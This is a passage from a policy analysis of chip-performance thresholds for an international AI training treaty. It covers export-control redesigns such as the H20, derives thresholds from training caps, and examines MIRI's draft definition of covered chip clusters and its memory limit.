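| RTX 4090 D (2023 rule) | 4,708 | 7.7 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | None dedicated |

DeepSeek's experience suggests that the slower links made training harder but did not prevent it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes the reduced bandwidth as a challenge for demanding work. DeepSeek's engineers avoided the training method that needs the most traffic within a server and designed the software to overlap communication with computation.

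This example comes from one developer with an unusually efficient model, and nobody has published how much faster the same run would have been on H100s. But an H800 has as much raw computing power as an H100. At the 50 percent utilization that Scher and colleagues assume, 2,048 H800s would reach the training cap in MIRI's draft treaty in about 11 days.

### The H20 and RTX 4090 D

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the interconnect condition with performance density. The A800 and H800 then needed licenses, because NVIDIA had never lowered their TPP. NVIDIA responded with chips that stayed below the new thresholds.

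The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 at which one branch of the control begins, and its performance density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 minimum for another branch. NVIDIA reached these figures by disabling much of the H100's arithmetic capacity. The disabled circuits still count toward the chip's silicon area, so performance density fell along with TPP. NVIDIA could also restore the full link speed, which the rule no longer measured, and give the chip more and faster memory than the original H100.

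NVIDIA's L20 and L2 also fall just below the thresholds. Based on NVIDIA's published rates, the L20 has a performance density of about 3.14, against a threshold of 3.2, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, against a threshold of 1,600. CSET lists both among the chips that makers cut down for China, along with special versions of three Intel products.

*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) notes that the controls reached flagship consumer products as well as data-center chips. The RTX 4090 gaming card needed a license because its TPP exceeded 4,800, the point at which chips not meant for data centers lose their exemption. NVIDIA disabled about 11 percent of the card's arithmetic units, kept the same memory, and sold the result as the RTX 4090 D, which qualified for the exemption. The 4090 D's performance density is still well above 5.92, so an identical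 chip marketed for data centers would have been controlled.

The 2023 thresholds did reduce the training performance of exportable chips. It takes almost seven H20s to match the peak rate of one H100, and Verdict, citing Bloomberg, reported that the H20 falls short of NVIDIA's flagship chips in training but suits inference. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best NVIDIA chip in the United States, the B300, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the best chip the company could export under the 2025 rules. But the B300 has only twice the H20's memory bandwidth.

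### Criteria for bandwidth

In April 2025, the US government turned to bandwidth as a criterion and told NVIDIA that it now needed a license to export the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to a company statement reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's MI308 came under the same controls and that NVIDIA expected a $5.5 billion charge. A later Fortune (2025) article reported that by late July the government had signaled it might allow H20 sales after all.

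This criterion used an existing chip as the benchmark and gave no formula for the "combination". A single government can apply such a criterion because it decides each license application itself. Treaty members would need to know in advance how to compare a chip that has more memory bandwidth but slower links than the H20 with one that has less bandwidth but faster links.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 licensing rule set a limit of 6,500 GB/s on total memory bandwidth, alongside a TPP limit of 21,000. A chip had to be below both limits to qualify for case-by-case review, so the maker of a chip that exceeded both could no longer qualify by reducing only one figure.

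BIS appears to have fitted these limits to existing products. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,918 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. NVIDIA's H200, the other chip that BIS names, has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. NVIDIA's B200 exceeds both limits. Some chips under the TPP limit would still exceed the bandwidth limit. Ma and Patterson give 2,048 GB/s for one stack of HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, so a chip with four stacks at full speed would exceed the bandwidth limit however low its TPP.

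The rule also limited redesigns by applying only to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a company could not release a new chip just under the thresholds and qualify for the easier review. But the Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 and some AMD chips also qualified. It estimates that China could import computing power equal to 2.3 million H200s if the United States approved every newly eligible type up to the rule's volume cap.

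### Designing to the line under a treaty

Chipmakers could legally sell the A800, H20 and RTX 4090 D because export controls did not cover them at the time. A treaty with a published threshold would also encourage makers to design around it, as older limits on warships did. How much this matters depends on what the treaty tries to restrict.

The H800 would have seriously undermined a treaty that caps training, since it kept all of the H100's arithmetic performance. The H20 is less of a problem, because NVIDIA had to give up most of the chip's training performance to get under the threshold, which is what a training threshold is meant to achieve. If a treaty also aims to limit how many copies of a powerful model a country can run, leaving out the H20 would be a large gap, and the treaty needs some measure of memory.

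Drafters could add an anti-circumvention clause that covers any chip whose maker altered a covered design mainly to avoid the treaty's duties. That purpose would be hard to prove, because makers routinely disable part of a chip so they can sell dies with manufacturing faults, and the ordinary RTX 4090 already has some circuits switched off. A clause based on equivalent performance would avoid the question of motive, but inspectors would need an agreed test program, which they don't need when a threshold uses a theoretical peak rate.

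A more practical clause might treat every new accelerator design as covered until a joint body has classified it. This would adapt the January 2026 rule's restriction to existing products and remove the advantage of releasing a slightly altered chip before treaty members can react. But it would delay harmless products and require companies to disclose designs to a body that includes their competitors' governments.

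The other obvious response is to add more measures, which work best as alternatives, so that a chip is covered if it exceeds the threshold for any one of them. But each measure needs a definition, and the export-control record suggests that definitions cause trouble. After the 2022 rule, companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry and asked how to add up a chip's transfer rate over all its connections. BIS answered that it was keeping the transfer-rate criterion, but the new thresholds in the same document do not include one.

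Memory bandwidth raises similar questions. The January 2026 rule specifies that memory counts whether inside or outside the chip's package, and that memory reached through another connection counts under either memory or interconnect bandwidth, but not both. Its definition covers only dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the usual working memory of AI chips. Ma and Patterson describe a proposed kind of stacked flash memory that would hold model weights and deliver 1,638 GB/s per stack. Because flash is not DRAM, its bandwidth would not count on a literal reading. A treaty with the same wording could miss inference chips that use this kind of memory.

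Every extra measure also gives negotiators another number to dispute, since each government has a reason to prefer measures on which its own chips score low. A treaty that covers only training could reasonably keep TPP as its main test and record memory and interconnect figures in declarations without setting thresholds for them. Members would then see any trend towards memory-heavy designs early, and classifying chips would stay fairly simple.

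### General-purpose processors

Thresholds based on arithmetic can also cover chips that nobody meant to control. CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products, using data up to 2024, and found that some central processing units (CPUs) had reached the American thresholds. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need notification before export to China. Three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1, which CSET groups with CPUs, might need a full license.

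CSET thinks BIS probably did not intend the control to cover CPUs. The agency's list of example chips for the control omits them, while its list for a separate, much broader control includes them. CPUs are reaching the thresholds because designers now build matrix units into them. Sending data to a separate accelerator takes time, and writing software for one is harder, so some cloud companies run AI models directly on CPUs. As far as CSET's researchers know, customers use these CPUs mainly for inference rather than training.

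Rating a CPU also takes more judgment, because makers seldom publish its operations per second. CSET multiplies the operations each core can perform per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. The rater must still choose which speed to use, since CPUs have a guaranteed base clock and a faster boost clock.

Whether a chip is covered can depend on the clock speed used in the calculation. Recent Xeons can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per core in each cycle. At that rate, a 64-core server processor with 1,500 square millimetres of silicon has a TPP of 1,992 and a performance density of 1.3 at 1.9 gigahertz, so the control does not cover it. At a boost speed of 2.9 gigahertz, the figures rise to 3,041 and 2.0, and the chip is covered. CSET uses the boost speed that all cores can reach together, where makers publish it, and asks BIS to set a standard.

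At its boost speed, this general-purpose Xeon has a higher TPP than the H20. But a Xeon of this kind reads about 360 GB/s from memory, less than a tenth of the H20's rate, and would be far worse for serving a large model. Ranking the two chips by TPP alone makes the Xeon look like the greater concern.

CSET expects a growing share of CPUs to exceed the thresholds. If BIS keeps export controls on them, CSET expects American makers to sell versions with the matrix units disabled. Intel did something similar with its 2021 Alder Lake processors, disabling a vector feature first through microcode (low-level software inside the chip) and later through a permanent physical change. A treaty that exempted chips with disabled circuits would have to require permanent physical changes, because an owner might reverse a software change.

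Exempting CPUs by name would spare most ordinary servers, but it would also give chipmakers a reason to label chips with large matrix units as CPUs. CSET also warns that a country could use exempt CPUs for inference and free its specialized accelerators for developing new models.

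## Working back from a cap on training to a performance threshold

Drafters of a treaty that caps training can derive a performance threshold from the cap, whereas the thresholds in ECCN 3A090 aren't tied to a particular amount of training. They start from the largest training run the treaty permits and calculate how fast a chip can be before the treaty has to cover it. The calculation is short, but most of its inputs are estimates.

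### From total operations to a rate per chip

The computation in a training run is the product of four quantities:

C = N × R × u × T

C is the total compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, R is the peak rate of each chip in FLOP/s, u is the utilization and T is the running time in seconds. N × R is the combined peak rate of the chips. Multiplying it by u gives the rate they actually achieve, and multiplying that by T gives C.

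To find a coverage threshold, drafters set C to the training cap and N to the number of uncovered chips that a violator could use in one run. They then solve for R:

R = C / (N × u × T)

Chips slower than R can stay uncovered, because N of them could not reach the cap in time T. In 16-bit arithmetic, an R of 100 TFLOP/s corresponds to a TPP of 1,600, and an R of 300 TFLOP/s corresponds to a TPP of 4,800.

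The same relation yields the times that Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s. An H100 has a peak rate of about 1,979 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them at 50 percent utilization achieve 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The draft agreement requires approval and monitoring starting at 10^22 FLOP, which takes 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, at this rate. The prohibition begins at 10^24 FLOP, which takes 100 times as long, or two years.

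The draft also prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which covers further training of any existing model, including those created before the agreement. The same 16 chips would reach that limit in 73 days. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have openly released many of them. Someone could therefore violate the agreement much sooner by modifying one of these models than by training a new one, and the two-year figure does not apply to that case.

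Utilization of 50 percent is optimistic for a violator. At 30 percent, the 16 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year of 8-bit arithmetic. They would need 3.3 years to reach the cap, or 6.7 years in 16-bit arithmetic.

### What drafters set and what they assume

Negotiators have to agree on what counts toward C as well as its value. Under the definition in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a model's total includes the computation used for data preparation and fine-tuning. If developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, the larger model's training counts too, but trial models that people examine and discard do not. Two treaties with the same value of C could therefore permit different amounts of computation.

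Instead of capping each run, a treaty could give each researcher or developer a budget of operations that resets after a given period, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes. The treaty would then fix T as well as C. With a cap on each run, as in MIRI's draft, T is open-ended because a violator can respond to a hardware limit by running the hardware for longer.

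Drafters might choose T by estimating how long a forbidden training run could continue before inspectors or intelligence agencies found it. Developers today have little reason to train one model for several years, because models started later with better chips and methods would surpass it. A treaty that held back both chips and methods would remove much of this drawback to long runs. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues, is meant to hold for at least 20 years, and a chip that kept working that long would perform 20 times as many operations as it does in one year.

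Utilization is an engineering estimate. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) assumed 60 percent for NVIDIA's A100, based on anecdotal evidence. He then multiplied his cost estimates by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster problems, which implies an effective utilization of 40 percent. Using a single utilization figure for all chips may also become less realistic over time. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that peak rates grow less comparable as chip designs diversify.

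For a treaty, it is more cautious to assume high utilization and a long running time, since both lower the permitted rate per chip. The examples below assume 30 percent utilization and a running time of one year, which makes them fairly lenient. The low utilization is reasonable for uncovered chips because many have less memory and slower links than data-center accelerators.

N, the number of uncovered chips that one violator could devote to a single training run, is the hardest quantity to estimate. It may be far smaller than the number of uncovered chips in the world. A per-chip performance threshold does not limit N, because anyone may buy as many uncovered chips as the market will supply.

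### The proposed caps

The values of C in published proposals differ by up to a factor of 1,000. The table below combines Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of these values with the proposals' own wording.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training above a critical amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as the proposal's strict limit, but the paper itself gives that number only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

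| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Lower level with duties | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | None given | 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: license | Prohibition above 10^19 FLOP/s, license above 10^17 |
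| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: registration | Prohibition of inference above 10^20 FLOP/s, extra checks on clusters above 10^18 |

Much of the spread comes from different aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop capabilities from advancing, so they set their cap slightly below the compute used to train strong 2025 models such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP). They expect models trained below the cap with current algorithms to be safe, and want some margin in case algorithms improve.

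A cap of 10^25 FLOP would also have prohibited existing models. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models above that level by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. A cap of 10^27 FLOP was above the 2025 frontier, which *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* puts at roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

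Limits in FLOP/s apply to N × R, the combined peak rate of a group of chips. Dividing a training cap by such a limit gives the time the largest permitted group would need to reach the cap. Under the 10^19 FLOP/s limit in *A Narrow Path*, that group would take 3.2 years to perform 10^27 FLOP at its full peak rate and more than ten years at 30 percent utilization, so inspectors would have years to notice a forbidden run.

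Al Ramiah and colleagues cite figures of 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters and 10^25 FLOP for training, but a cluster with that peak rate would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than four days at 30 percent utilization. The two figures resemble the cluster threshold in the revoked American executive order and the training threshold in the EU AI Act, which officials wrote for separate purposes. A treaty that copied both would let operators keep undeclared clusters that could break the cap within a week.

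The 10^20 FLOP/s limit in *Keep the Future Human* restricts how fast anyone may run a finished model, not what hardware they may use for training. A cluster of that size could reach the 10^27 training cap in about 13 months at 30 percent utilization. The proposal relies on other measures to prevent this, including a requirement that hardware in any fast-linked cluster above 10^18 FLOP/s get regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing.

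### How many chips fit under each cap

The table below gives the number of chips at each performance level needed to reach a cap in one year, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 30 percent utilization. The first three levels are the TPP thresholds in ECCN 3A090, and the last is the H100's.

| TPP of each chip | 16-bit peak rate | Chips to reach 10^24 FLOP | Chips to reach 10^25 FLOP | Chips to reach 10^27 FLOP |
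|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 100 TFLOP/s | 1,060 | 10,600 | 1,060,000 |
| 2,400 | 150 TFLOP/s | 705 | 7,050 | 705,000 |
| 4,800 | 300 TFLOP/s | 352 | 3,520 | 352,000 |
| 15,824 | 989 TFLOP/s | 107 | 1,070 | 107,000 |

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 performs 300 trillion operations a second at its peak and 90 trillion at 30 percent utilization. Over the 31.5 million seconds in a year, that comes to 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, so about 350 such chips running for a year would reach the cap in MIRI's draft. With a threshold of 1,600, a violator limited to uncovered chips would need three times as many.

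Products already on the market come close to these figures. About 360 RTX 4090 D gaming cards, which fall just below the 4,800 threshold, have enough arithmetic capacity to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, as do about 710 H20s. These are lower bounds on what a real project would need, since gaming cards have little memory and might not reach 30 percent utilization in a large run. Even so, needing several hundred chips is a weak obstacle for a government or a large company.

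Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the violator would need more than 350,000 chips just below the 4,800 threshold. Someone would probably notice purchases and electricity use on that scale. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect facilities above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A year-long run to 10^27 FLOP takes about 107,000 H100-equivalents, well above that level. Year-long runs to 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP take only about 1,070 and 107, well below it.

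### Starting from a number of uncovered chips

Drafters can also choose N first and then calculate the threshold. Suppose they want to ensure that 10,000 uncovered chips could not perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. At 30 percent utilization, each chip could have a peak rate of at most 10.6 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a TPP of about 170.

A TPP threshold of 170 is within the range of old consumer GPUs. Based on NVIDIA's published rates, the GeForce GTX 1060, a mid-range gaming card from 2016, has a TPP of about 140, and the GTX 1070 from the same year has about 207. MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, which implies a TPP between about 1,600 and 5,300 for that hardware. The threshold would impose treaty duties on nearly all of it.

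The threshold rises in proportion to the cap. For 10,000 chips and a cap of 10^25 FLOP, it is a TPP of about 1,690, slightly above the lowest TPP threshold in ECCN 3A090. For a cap of 10^27 FLOP, it is about 169,000, more than four times the TPP of NVIDIA's B200, so 10,000 of any chip rated so far could not reach the cap.

The next table returns to the 10^24 cap and changes one assumption at a time.

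| Assumption changed | Highest safe TPP |
|---|---|
| None (10,000 chips, 30 percent utilization, one year) | 169 |
| Utilization of 50 percent | 101 |
| Utilization of 3 percent | 1,690 |
| Running time of two years | 85 |
| Running time of 20 years | 8.5 |
| 1,000 chips | 1,690 |
| 100,000 chips | 17 |

Plausible utilization values change the threshold by less than a factor of two for data-center hardware, but by much more for scattered consumer devices. If poor links held the consumer devices' utilization to 3 percent, a threshold near 1,690 would keep 10,000 of them below the cap, and the American numbers would be about right. The disagreement over pooled gaming GPUs, with Aarne and Petrie on one side and Scher and Thiergart on the other, could therefore move the threshold tenfold.

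Relying on the low figure would be risky. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which distributed training produced models of comparable quality with roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed between chips. Slow connections may therefore be a much smaller handicap than when the first export controls appeared.

The American thresholds thus suit a treaty with a high cap. At 10^27 FLOP, a violator would need so many chips below the threshold that other evidence should expose the run. At 10^25 FLOP, a threshold of 1,600 works only if nobody can secretly use more than about 10,000 uncovered chips in one run. At 10^24 FLOP, a per-chip threshold that exempts ordinary computers gives little protection unless another provision limits how many chips one owner can combine. MIRI's draft does this through its threshold for groups of chips, which limits N × R directly,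 so the speed of each chip no longer affects the result.

### How the counting rule changes the answer

All the chip counts so far assume 16-bit arithmetic. Many chips run faster on numbers with fewer bits, so the result depends on whether a cap counts operations as executed or converts them to 16-bit equivalents.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 can perform 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 600 trillion at 8 bits or 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. If the treaty counts every operation equally, reaching 10^24 operations in a year takes about 352 of these chips at 16 bits, 176 at 8 bits or 88 at 4 bits. If the treaty weights each operation by its bit length, so that an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one, the number is 352 at every precision. The threshold that keeps 10,000 chips under the cap is a TPP of 169 with this weighting. Without it, the threshold falls to 85 if the chips run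 at 8 bits and 42 if they run at 4 bits.

Scher and colleagues count either the number of operations or the number of 16-bit equivalents, whichever is higher. Assuming that 16-bit equivalents scale with bit length, a 32-bit operation counts as two and an 8-bit operation still counts as one. Their time estimate for 16 H100s uses the 8-bit rate, which is consistent with this rule. A drafter who used their cap but calculated the threshold from 16-bit rates would set it twice as high as the cap requires.

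The right rule depends on how much each kind of operation contributes to training. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy matrix arithmetic in training DeepSeek-V3, so 8-bit training is practical for a strong model. If an 8-bit operation contributes nearly as much to training as a 16-bit one, counting it as half would almost double the effective cap. Counting 4-bit operations in full may be too strict if they turn out to contribute less.

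On some chips, speed differs between precisions by more than bit length would suggest. The RTX 5090 is eight times as fast in its 4-bit mode as in one of its 16-bit modes. A year-long run to 10^24 operations, counted as executed, would take 63 cards in the faster mode and about 505 in the slower one. A treaty needs to name the precision behind its calculation, or governments will get very different answers from the same datasheet. The cap should also refer to "operations" rather than floating-point operations, since a chip can do part of the work with whole numbers.

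### Whether 16 H100s is too strict

Disputes about hardware follow directly from the choice of C, as MIRI's group threshold shows. In an online discussion of the draft, one commenter called the threshold of 16 H100s a bit too low, arguing that the largest training runs so far had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and had caused no catastrophe. At 50 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to perform that much computation, far longer than any ban is likely to last.

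The commenter suggested that a delay of around 50 years would be enough. With an allowance for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, that delay gives a limit of about 64 H100s. The commenter also noted that 16 H100s don't have enough memory for a frontier training run, a constraint the equation does not include.

A member of MIRI's team replied that the two sides were using different caps. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, which is one five-hundredth of the commenter's figure. The reply also recommended using the H100's 8-bit rate, which is twice as fast. Together these changes reduce the commenter's 1,981 years by a factor of 1,000, to about two years, which matches the draft. Under the same assumptions, 64 H100s would reach the cap in six months.

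The reply addresses the arithmetic but not the commenter's main point, that existing models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP have not proved catastrophic. MIRI defends the lower cap by arguing that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, and that better algorithms could make a given amount more dangerous later. A negotiator who accepts that reasoning will find a threshold of 64 H100s too high. One who would allow training up to 10^27 FLOP could raise the group threshold to 16,000 H100s and keep the same two-year delay.

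The threshold is also less burdensome than a ban on larger groups would be, because owners of more than 16 H100s could keep using them in declared facilities under monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so some academic researchers would have to meet these requirements.

Scher and colleagues considered a lower threshold of 8 H100-equivalents. This would double the time to reach each limit, to four years for the main cap and about five months for post-training. They chose 16 partly because smaller groups of chips are harder to find. Halving the threshold might also do little to stop research into better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates that even a strict limit of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half the algorithmic advances in its catalog.

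## Counting groups of chips instead of single chips

A treaty can also cover a whole set of chips when their combined TPP exceeds a threshold. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Each country would have to keep its covered chip clusters in declared facilities, where the other parties could monitor them.

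### What makes chips a set

The capacity limit is 16 times the H100's TPP of 15,824, or 253,184. A set must exceed that limit, so two standard eight-chip H100 servers fall just outside the definition. The draft gives three such servers in one building, or 24 H100-equivalents, as one of its examples of a covered cluster.

Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions. The first is that they are in the same place. The draft doesn't specify a distance, though the example of the three servers suggests that being in one building is enough. It doesn't mention ownership either, so if two research groups in the same university building each own ten H100s, the twenty chips form a covered cluster even though neither group owns all of them.

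The second condition is that the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this is slower than the links between AI machines but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 server has eight 400 Gbit/s ports for connecting to other servers, so the limit is less than one percent of that server's capacity. But the limit applies to the total across all links, which grows with the number of machines, and the draft doesn't specify which connections to count.

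Under the third condition, chips form a cluster if their owners have networked them to run workloads together, regardless of how far apart the chips are or how fast the links are.

The draft's other examples, the last of which is "every supercomputer", are well above the limit. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, is about 164 H100-equivalents at the B200's rating. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is nearly 300 at the company's published rates, and a pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips is about 30.

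The revoked US Executive Order 14110 used a much narrower definition. It covered only machines that were in a single data center, had links above 100 Gbit/s, and together reached a peak of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). It did not specify a numerical precision, so about 101,000 H100s would have reached the limit in 16-bit arithmetic and about half as many in 8-bit. Ansari credits the order with showing that governments can administer this kind of reporting, but nobody tested how accurate the reporting would be if operators wanted to evade it.

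*Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines a large-scale cluster only by its combined computing power, which must match that of thousands of top AI chips, regardless of where the chips are. Moving a server therefore doesn't change which cluster it belongs to. But someone has to establish that chips in different cities belong to the same cluster, which is easier for thousands of chips than for seventeen.

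### Why the draft adds up capacity

Scher and colleagues start from a broad category, "advanced computer chips", which includes everything made at the 28-nanometre generation or better. AI chips are those designed mainly for AI, though the draft also accounts for other hardware that owners can repurpose. Since Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other chips, they look at what a set of chips could do together. The draft requires monitoring if the owner could configure the set to train or run AI models and its combined performance is above the limit.

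Small differences between chips matter less when the limit applies to a group. Under ECCN 3A090, cutting a chip's TPP from 4,800 to 4,700 can move it to a less restricted category. Under the group limit, it takes 53 of the faster chips or 54 of the slower ones to make a covered cluster, so the redesign gains the buyer one chip. A false rating also does less harm. If a maker understates a chip's TPP by ten percent, the owner can keep about ten percent more of them, whereas the same understatement could exempt the chip from a per-chip threshold.

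Adding up capacity still requires a definition of an AI chip, because the draft's definition of a covered cluster begins with "any set of AI chips". Japan's Fugaku supercomputer has no GPUs, and its CPUs have a combined 16-bit peak of roughly 2,200 H100-equivalents. The draft's reference to every supercomputer includes Fugaku only if CPUs count as AI chips. If they do, 84 of the 64-core Xeon processors described earlier, running at their boost speed, also make a covered cluster. A company could have that many in a few racks of ordinary business servers.

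Laptops raise the same problem, since the draft lists neural processing units (NPUs) among AI chips. Microsoft requires Copilot+ laptops to have an NPU with at least 40 TOPS. In 8-bit arithmetic, 40 TOPS is a TPP of 320, so 800 of these laptops in one office building would together exceed 16 H100-equivalents.

MIRI does not want inspectors visiting an office because of its laptops. The annex on AI chips, which has not yet been written, could exclude any chip below a certain TPP from the total. This floor could be lower than the thresholds in 3A090, because counting a chip toward a total puts no duty on someone who owns only a few. A floor of 1,000 would exclude the laptops and still count data-center chips as slow as NVIDIA's T4. It would not solve the problem for the Xeons, which would still count because each has a TPP of about 3,000.

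The draft also softens the effects of overbroad coverage by letting the body that runs the agreement use different verification methods for different clusters, depending on how likely each is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A military data center that does no AI work would still have to be declared, but its inspections could be less intrusive.

### The memory limit added in 2026

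The first version of the definition counted only computing capacity. That wording remains in the treaty text on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The text rounds the H100's performance to 990 TFLOP/s, which puts the limit at 253,440 instead of 253,184. According to a footnote, 16 H100-equivalents is twice the amount that the book called clearly safe, but is "likely still safe for some time yet".

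In April 2026, MIRI announced a second limit, which covers any set of chips with more than 1,280 GB of total accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The earlier text prohibited using separate small groups of chips together for forbidden training, but such groups were hard to police.

MIRI estimated that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and require five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, and MIRI summarized it before the full report came out on May 28. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends limits on both memory and computing capacity. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, Rahman also estimates about five times as many sites, but a cost increase of roughly 50 percent.

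The cost estimate therefore fell by about half between the summary and the report, and neither figure would stop a government that badly wanted the model. The number of sites probably matters more than the cost. Every extra site needs equipment, premises and staff, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies another chance to notice the evasion. Rahman accepts that the memory limit makes evasion harder but not impossible. A later summary from MIRI adds that group limits need support from chip tracking and whistleblower programs.

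The table below shows how many chips of one type make a covered cluster under the revised definition, based on the makers' published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Smallest covered set | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 14 chips | Memory |
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 17 chips | Memory |
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 17 chips | Both |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 180 GB | 8 chips | Both |
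| Google TPU v6e | 14,688 | 32 GB | 18 chips | Computing capacity |
| NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 38 chips | Computing capacity |

The memory limit partly corrects for TPP's omission of memory, but it also covers sets of chips that could do little training on their own. Fourteen H20s, for example, have the computing capacity of about two H100s. On the assumptions behind MIRI's two-year figure, they would need about 15 years to reach the training cap, but their owner would still have to declare them and accept monitoring.

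Rahman expects little collateral burden because research workstations with four to eight GPUs and eight-chip servers with 640 GB of memory fall well below the limit. That is true of H100-generation servers, but a single eight-chip B200 server exceeds both limits, with 1,440 GB of memory and 18 H100-equivalents of computing power. At the rate of progress that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, one chip would equal 16 H100s about four years after the B200, so the group limit would then cover single chips. The draft's restrictions on research into faster AI chips are meant to prevent this.

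The wording of the memory limit also needs attention, because the revised definition refers to "accelerator memory" while MIRI's announcement and Rahman's recommendation refer to high-bandwidth memory. Gaming and graphics cards use a different kind of memory, which is why Rahman counts rendering farms among the exempt users, but that memory would appear to count under the definition as written.

### Coverage that depends on arrangement

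A group limit exempts people who own only a few powerful chips. Branch a.1 of ECCN 3A090 covers every RTX 5090, so a treaty that used it would impose duties on each person who bought one. Under MIRI's definition, nobody has to declare these cards until 38 of them are together.

The drawback of counting groups is that coverage can change overnight. An inspector can look up a chip's TPP, which stays the same wherever the chip goes, but whether the chip belongs to a covered cluster depends on what is near it and what it is connected to. A laboratory with two eight-chip H100 servers has nothing to declare, but it has a covered cluster once a third server arrives, even if nobody has plugged it in.

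Scher and colleagues try to control these changes with rules on records and conduct. Each country must submit a register of its clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register must list the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them and, where available, their serial numbers. Countries may not break up clusters to avoid the requirement. Smaller groups of chips can stay outside declared facilities as long as nobody combines them into a cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training.

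Several of these rules depend on intent. A company that closes an office and sends its servers to two other sites may have split a cluster for ordinary business reasons, and an inspector couldn't tell from the register alone. MIRI's limit is also low enough that such cases would be common. The US rule of November 2026 also adds up TPP, but its limit of 12 million for certain data centers is about 47 times MIRI's, so few businesses will cross it just by moving equipment.

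Owners of small clusters may face a heavier burden than owners of large ones. Large data centers can stay where they are, under private ownership, while small groups of chips might have to move to a bigger facility, where their owners would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already use chips remotely. It would probably be a serious burden, though, for a hospital or laboratory that bought its own machines to keep its data on site.

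A treaty could make coverage more stable by adding up chips by owner as well as by place. A company's total would then stay the same when it moved servers between its offices. Inspectors would have to trace ownership through subsidiaries and leasing firms, which is slow, but banks and tax authorities already do it. The treaty would still need the existing test of place and connection for chips that several owners use together.

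### Chips sold one at a time

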